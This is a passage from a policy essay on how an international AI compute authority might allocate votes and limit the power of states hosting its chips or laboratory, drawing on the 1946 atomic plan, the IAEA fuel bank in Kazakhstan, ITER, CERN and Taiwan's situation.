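### Equal votes, votes by population and the leaders' reply

One argument for equal votes is that states are equal. Another is that if every country has to submit to inspections and give up the right to build certain systems, each has some claim to an equal say. Equal votes are also simple, because nobody has to measure anything. Their weakness is that Lesotho's two million people would have as many votes as India's 1.5 billion.

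Allocating votes by population would treat people more equally, which makes sense if the danger is human extinction. But governments would cast the votes, and some of them don't answer to their people. China and India together would have about 35% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, while the United States would have 4%.

One objection is that the states holding the chips would not join on either basis. The Soviet Union refused to accept an American majority in 1946, and the United States now has more to lose than most of the states that could outvote it. It might fear a majority that spread its chips around the world as much as one that switched them off. Countries such as Ethiopia could reasonably vote for cheaper access to AI rather than slower development.

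States without chips have some leverage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others under which members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that failed to meet international standards. Countries other than the United States and China account for more than half of the world's GDP, so together they could make staying out expensive. But such a coalition would be hard to hold together, because each member would give up access to the best models while the leaders kept theirs.

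The IAEA's designated and elected governors vote together, but drafters could instead require a concurrent majority, with separate counts for states with and without chips. In a 40-member compute authority where five states hold nearly all the chips, a change to the training threshold might need three votes from those five and 18 from the other 35. Neither group could then tighten or relax the limit without majority support from the other.

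Under that arrangement, the original threshold would stand whenever the groups disagreed. The 35 states would therefore have most of their bargaining power before signing, while the leaders still wanted their signatures. Because the leaders could later block a low threshold or a guaranteed share of the benefits, these states could refuse to join unless the treaty itself included both.

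## What power would the country hosting the chips or the laboratory have?

The country hosting a data center could block a compute authority's decisions even after a vote, because it controls the local police, the electricity supply and visas for foreign staff. If it lost a vote, it could lock out the authority's staff and keep the chips. It might also get its way just by hinting that the grid may not have enough power for the data center next winter.

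### Spreading the atomic plants, 1946 to 1948

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American proposal for an international Atomic Development Authority, assumed that no guard could hold an international plant against the country around it. It allowed for a UN military guard but expected it to be "little more than a token". It relied instead on the Authority putting similar plants and stockpiles in several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its own soil would gain nothing its rivals lacked.

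The authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material small, and denature them where it could, to slow weapon-making after a seizure. The consultants estimated that a government would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other countries could use that year and the plants on their own territory to prepare.

The consultants wanted the authority's charter to specify where the plants would go, so governments would have negotiated the shares before the authority had a board. They proposed no percentages, and they listed how to stop one nation's stockpile from growing "unduly large" as an open question. Baruch repeated in June that the authority should distribute dangerous activities around the world. The majority plan that the General Assembly approved in 1948 called for quotas in the treaty, but nobody ever set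 the numbers.

Strategic balance, rather than economics, would have decided which countries got the most dangerous nuclear plants, even though these plants also generated electricity and countries short of coal might have wanted several. The host could then have chosen the location within its borders and received the electricity at the plant's boundary. Countries could have bid against each other for the safer reactors.

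The existing plants would stay in the United States until the authority had built others elsewhere. The consultants presented this as a reassurance, because a breakdown during the transition would leave the United States in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The Soviet Union had little reason to be reassured by this. An AI authority would start with a similar imbalance, since about three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

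Other countries would also have far less warning if a host seized chips than if it seized uranium. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a site with 100,000 of them would pass their upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in about 12 days. The host could also copy any trained models at the site and keep the copies even if it later returned the building. Spreading the chips across ten sites in ten countries would prevent any one host from dominating them, but it would give ten governments a chance to copy the models.

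Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so an authority could wire a site with slow cables as a rough equivalent of denaturing. A government that seized the site would have to install new networking equipment before it could train a large model. This works for data centers that only run existing models, but not for a joint laboratory, which needs fast cables for training.

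### What a host-state agreement contains

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can supply to member states as reactor fuel. The reserve held 90 metric tons in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The IAEA and Kazakhstan signed a host-state agreement in August 2015, which came into force in January 2017. The table summarizes the agreement's text, as given in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), and outlines how similar terms might work for an authority's data center.

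| Subject | Terms for the fuel bank | Problem for a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Inviolability | Kazakhstan may not search, seize or expropriate IAEA property, and its officials need the director-general's consent to reach the uranium | They need no consent for safety inspections or emergencies, and a host could declare an emergency |
| Immunities | Kazakhstan may not arrest the agency's foreign staff or prosecute them for official acts | Kazakh citizens on the staff have no protection from arrest |
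| Transit | The agency's goods are free of customs duties and of import and export bans | The agency must list the goods 90 days ahead, which is slow for spare parts |
| Utilities | The agency gets power, water and internet at government rates, with the priority of the most important state bodies | A data center stops as soon as the power does |
| Security | Kazakh police guard the perimeter | The same police could keep the authority out |
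| Disputes | Three arbitrators decide | Appointing them can take a year |
| Termination | The agreement runs for ten years and renews itself; either side can end it a year after giving notice of a serious breach | The host would have the chips during that year |

The IAEA owns the uranium, but a local company with a Kazakh license operates the warehouse. Kazakh law applies unless the agreement provides otherwise. The agency can add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, which would reveal a break-in but not prevent one.

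Kazakhstan hosts the IAEA's uranium fuel bank and bears most of its running costs. The IAEA bought the uranium and pays for shipping, but Kazakhstan covers the electricity, heating and local staff, and charges rent of one euro a year. A data center with 100,000 H100s draws more than 100 megawatts, so few countries would host one on the same terms without wanting something in return, such as a share of the computing time.

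An international authority may need the cooperation of its host's neighbors as well as its host. Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the IAEA made a separate agreement with Russia in June 2015 to move uranium and equipment across Russian territory. A data center in a landlocked country would depend on its neighbors for both data cables and deliveries.

The fuel bank is an easy case in other ways. Uranium can sit untouched for months during a dispute, and Kazakhstan, which mines more of it than any other country, would gain little by taking 90 tons. If Kazakhstan's breach ended the agreement, the country would also have to pay to move the bank abroad. That expense might deter a government from seizing reactor fuel, but it would hardly matter to one that expected the chips to give it a decisive lead in AI.

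### Hosting a laboratory that others help to run

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is closer to a joint AI laboratory. The European Union is the host and pays about 45% of the construction cost. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each. Under the ITER Agreement of 2006, the council must decide some major questions unanimously, including the choice of director-general. On other questions it seeks consensus and, if that fails, holds a weighted vote. The members must agree unanimously on the weights, so the host doesn't automatically get control by paying about five times as much as any other member.

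Council decisions on safety and licensing need the host's agreement, and the project has to obey French safety law. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly of the reactor vessel because of unresolved safety questions. For an AI laboratory, a similar clause would give the host a veto over almost everything, since nearly any objection to a training run is about safety. But the authority could not easily leave the clause out, because few governments would let foreigners run a dangerous experiment on their territory without obeying any local law.

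The ITER Agreement also bars the host from withdrawing, although the other members may leave after ten years. A compute authority could copy this rule so that the host would at least have no legal way to keep the site.

Hosts have less formal influence at CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland. Each member state has one vote, although contributions follow national income, with Switzerland paying roughly 4% of the budget and Germany roughly 20%. But CERN's largest accelerator is a ring that runs under both host countries, so either host could stop it. Similarly, if a single training run were split between data centers in two countries, either country could stop it. To limit a host's power, an authority would need sites that can work independently.

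### Chips that stay where they are

Under MIRI's draft treaty, every country with a large data center would be a host, and its companies could keep owning the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each government would have to gather all clusters bigger than 16 H100s into declared sites. It would give the technical body a register of the chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. If the chips were in too many places to monitor, the technical body could tell the government to use fewer sites.

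A government would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval before moving chips, except for emergency transfers made for safety or security, which it could report afterwards. A government that wanted to hide chips could claim such an emergency, although inspectors would then ask to see them at the new site. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so a government couldn't write off working ones as scrap.

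Hosts would get some protection from intrusive inspection. A country would face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. These protections make the treaty easier to accept, but inspectors would have the least access to the buildings that a government guards most closely.

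The draft allows for chips that the council can disable remotely if it cannot verify what they are doing, but does not require them. Scher and colleagues also describe three stronger measures that they left out:

- off-switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses
- moving important data centers to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner left the treaty

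Moving chips to a third country, or putting the laboratory in neutral Singapore as ControlAI suggests, would only change which host the other members had to trust. A small host would probably be more cautious than a superpower because it would have more to fear from the other members, but one of them could also pressure it.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's chip factories are harder to replace than a data center. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. But China claims Taiwan, and most governments do not recognize it as a state, so it could not simply sign the treaty.

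Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the AI treaty and accept both routine and challenge inspections. The model is Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

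The comparison fails on inspections, because the IAEA sends its own staff, while MIRI's draft relies heavily on inspectors from member governments. Any training run in Taiwan above 10²² FLOP would presumably need approval from a Chinese official on site. Taiwan would be admitting representatives of a government that claims the island, and it would have no seat on the council they reported to.

A second problem is that the draft presumes members will refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the treaty. Read literally, this could cut Taiwan's TSMC off from new Dutch lithography machines. The drafters could treat Taiwan as a member for trade purposes, but equipment sales between members need the council's consensus, so China could block every new machine. An exemption written into the treaty would avoid this, if China agreed to it.

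Taiwan would have some leverage despite having no vote. Under the draft, production stops at any chip factory that the technical body cannot monitor. By turning inspectors away, Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, including those for American companies. The stoppage would hurt Taiwan's economy badly, so the threat would be most believable in a crisis where it had little left to lose.

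### Remote sites and remote switches

The IOCCR plan does nearly the opposite of the 1946 plan by keeping most advanced chips at a few sites, or even one. This makes monitoring easier but gives each host more to seize. To compensate, the sites would be far from cities, so that other states could bomb them with few civilian deaths. The sites might also have built-in devices to destroy the chips, in addition to the off-switches.

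Scher and colleagues' plan does not require data centers to be in remote locations. One reason is that the plan would start with existing large training centers, and many modern data centers are near cities. They also think an attacker could disable a data center without much harm to its surroundings.

The credibility of a bombing threat also depends on the host country. The threat might restrain Singapore or Norway, but it is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and would be the most likely hosts of the largest sites.

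### A host loses a vote and closes the site

Suppose an authority has ten member countries with one vote each and runs 100,000 H100s in one of those countries. The members vote nine to one to stop a training run, with the host voting against. The next morning, the host's police turn the foreign staff away, and local engineers keep the run going. The table shows what the other nine members could do under each design's rules.

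| Rules | What the other members could do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-bank agreement | Go to arbitration, or end the agreement and bill the host for moving the chips | Up to a year to appoint the arbitrators; a year to end the agreement |
| 1946 authority | Use the plants in their own countries and seek penalties against the host | At once, with a year or more before the host had a useful arsenal |
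| Scher and colleagues, host outside the council | Demand an explanation; have the council order an inspection or call for sanctions; attack as a last resort | Five days for the explanation; 24 hours for access once the council orders it; at once in an emergency |
| Scher and colleagues, host on the council | Impose their own sanctions, or attack as a last resort; the host can block any action by the council | At once in an emergency |
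| IOCCR | Switch off the chips with about three votes, or bomb the site | As soon as they vote, if the switch works |

The legal remedies are far too slow to keep the site below the upper limit in MIRI's draft. In the five days the draft allows for an explanation, the site could perform about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, 40 times that limit. If appointing the three arbitrators took a long time, the total could reach 3×10²⁷ FLOP before they were all in place.

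MIRI's draft gives members a legal basis for acting sooner. It presumes that unauthorized training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, and that presumption can justify "protective actions". The other members would have this basis within three hours, but they would have to decide almost as quickly whether to attack a country that had until then been their partner.

The host might instead shut off the power because the other nine members had voted to continue a run it thought too dangerous. Off-switches and missiles would not help those members, who would need chips elsewhere. If the authority had divided its chips equally among the ten countries, it would lose a tenth of its computing power when one site closed. Forethought's project, with half its chips outside the United States, would keep that half if the Americans shut down theirs. Under a treaty meant to halt AI development,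 a shutdown would do no harm, provided inspectors could confirm that the chips were still in the data center.

The host could defeat an off-switch by cutting the cable before the signal arrived. Chips that need regular license renewals avoid this weakness because they stop working if no renewal arrives. With weekly licenses, the seized site could perform at most about 6×10²⁵ FLOP before its chips stopped, and with daily licenses, less than 10²⁵.

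These figures assume that the host cannot break the locks. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and others that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. But that estimate assumes a state that tampers in secret and fears getting caught. A host that had already used its police to seize the chips would not need secrecy and could work on them in its own laboratories indefinitely.

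Licenses would also move the host's physical power to whoever renews them. If renewal needed unanimous approval, any one of the ten members could shut down the site by doing nothing. If it needed six votes, the host would depend on a majority that might turn against it. A country that already owns most of the world's chips would have little reason to install such locks unless its rivals' chips had them too.
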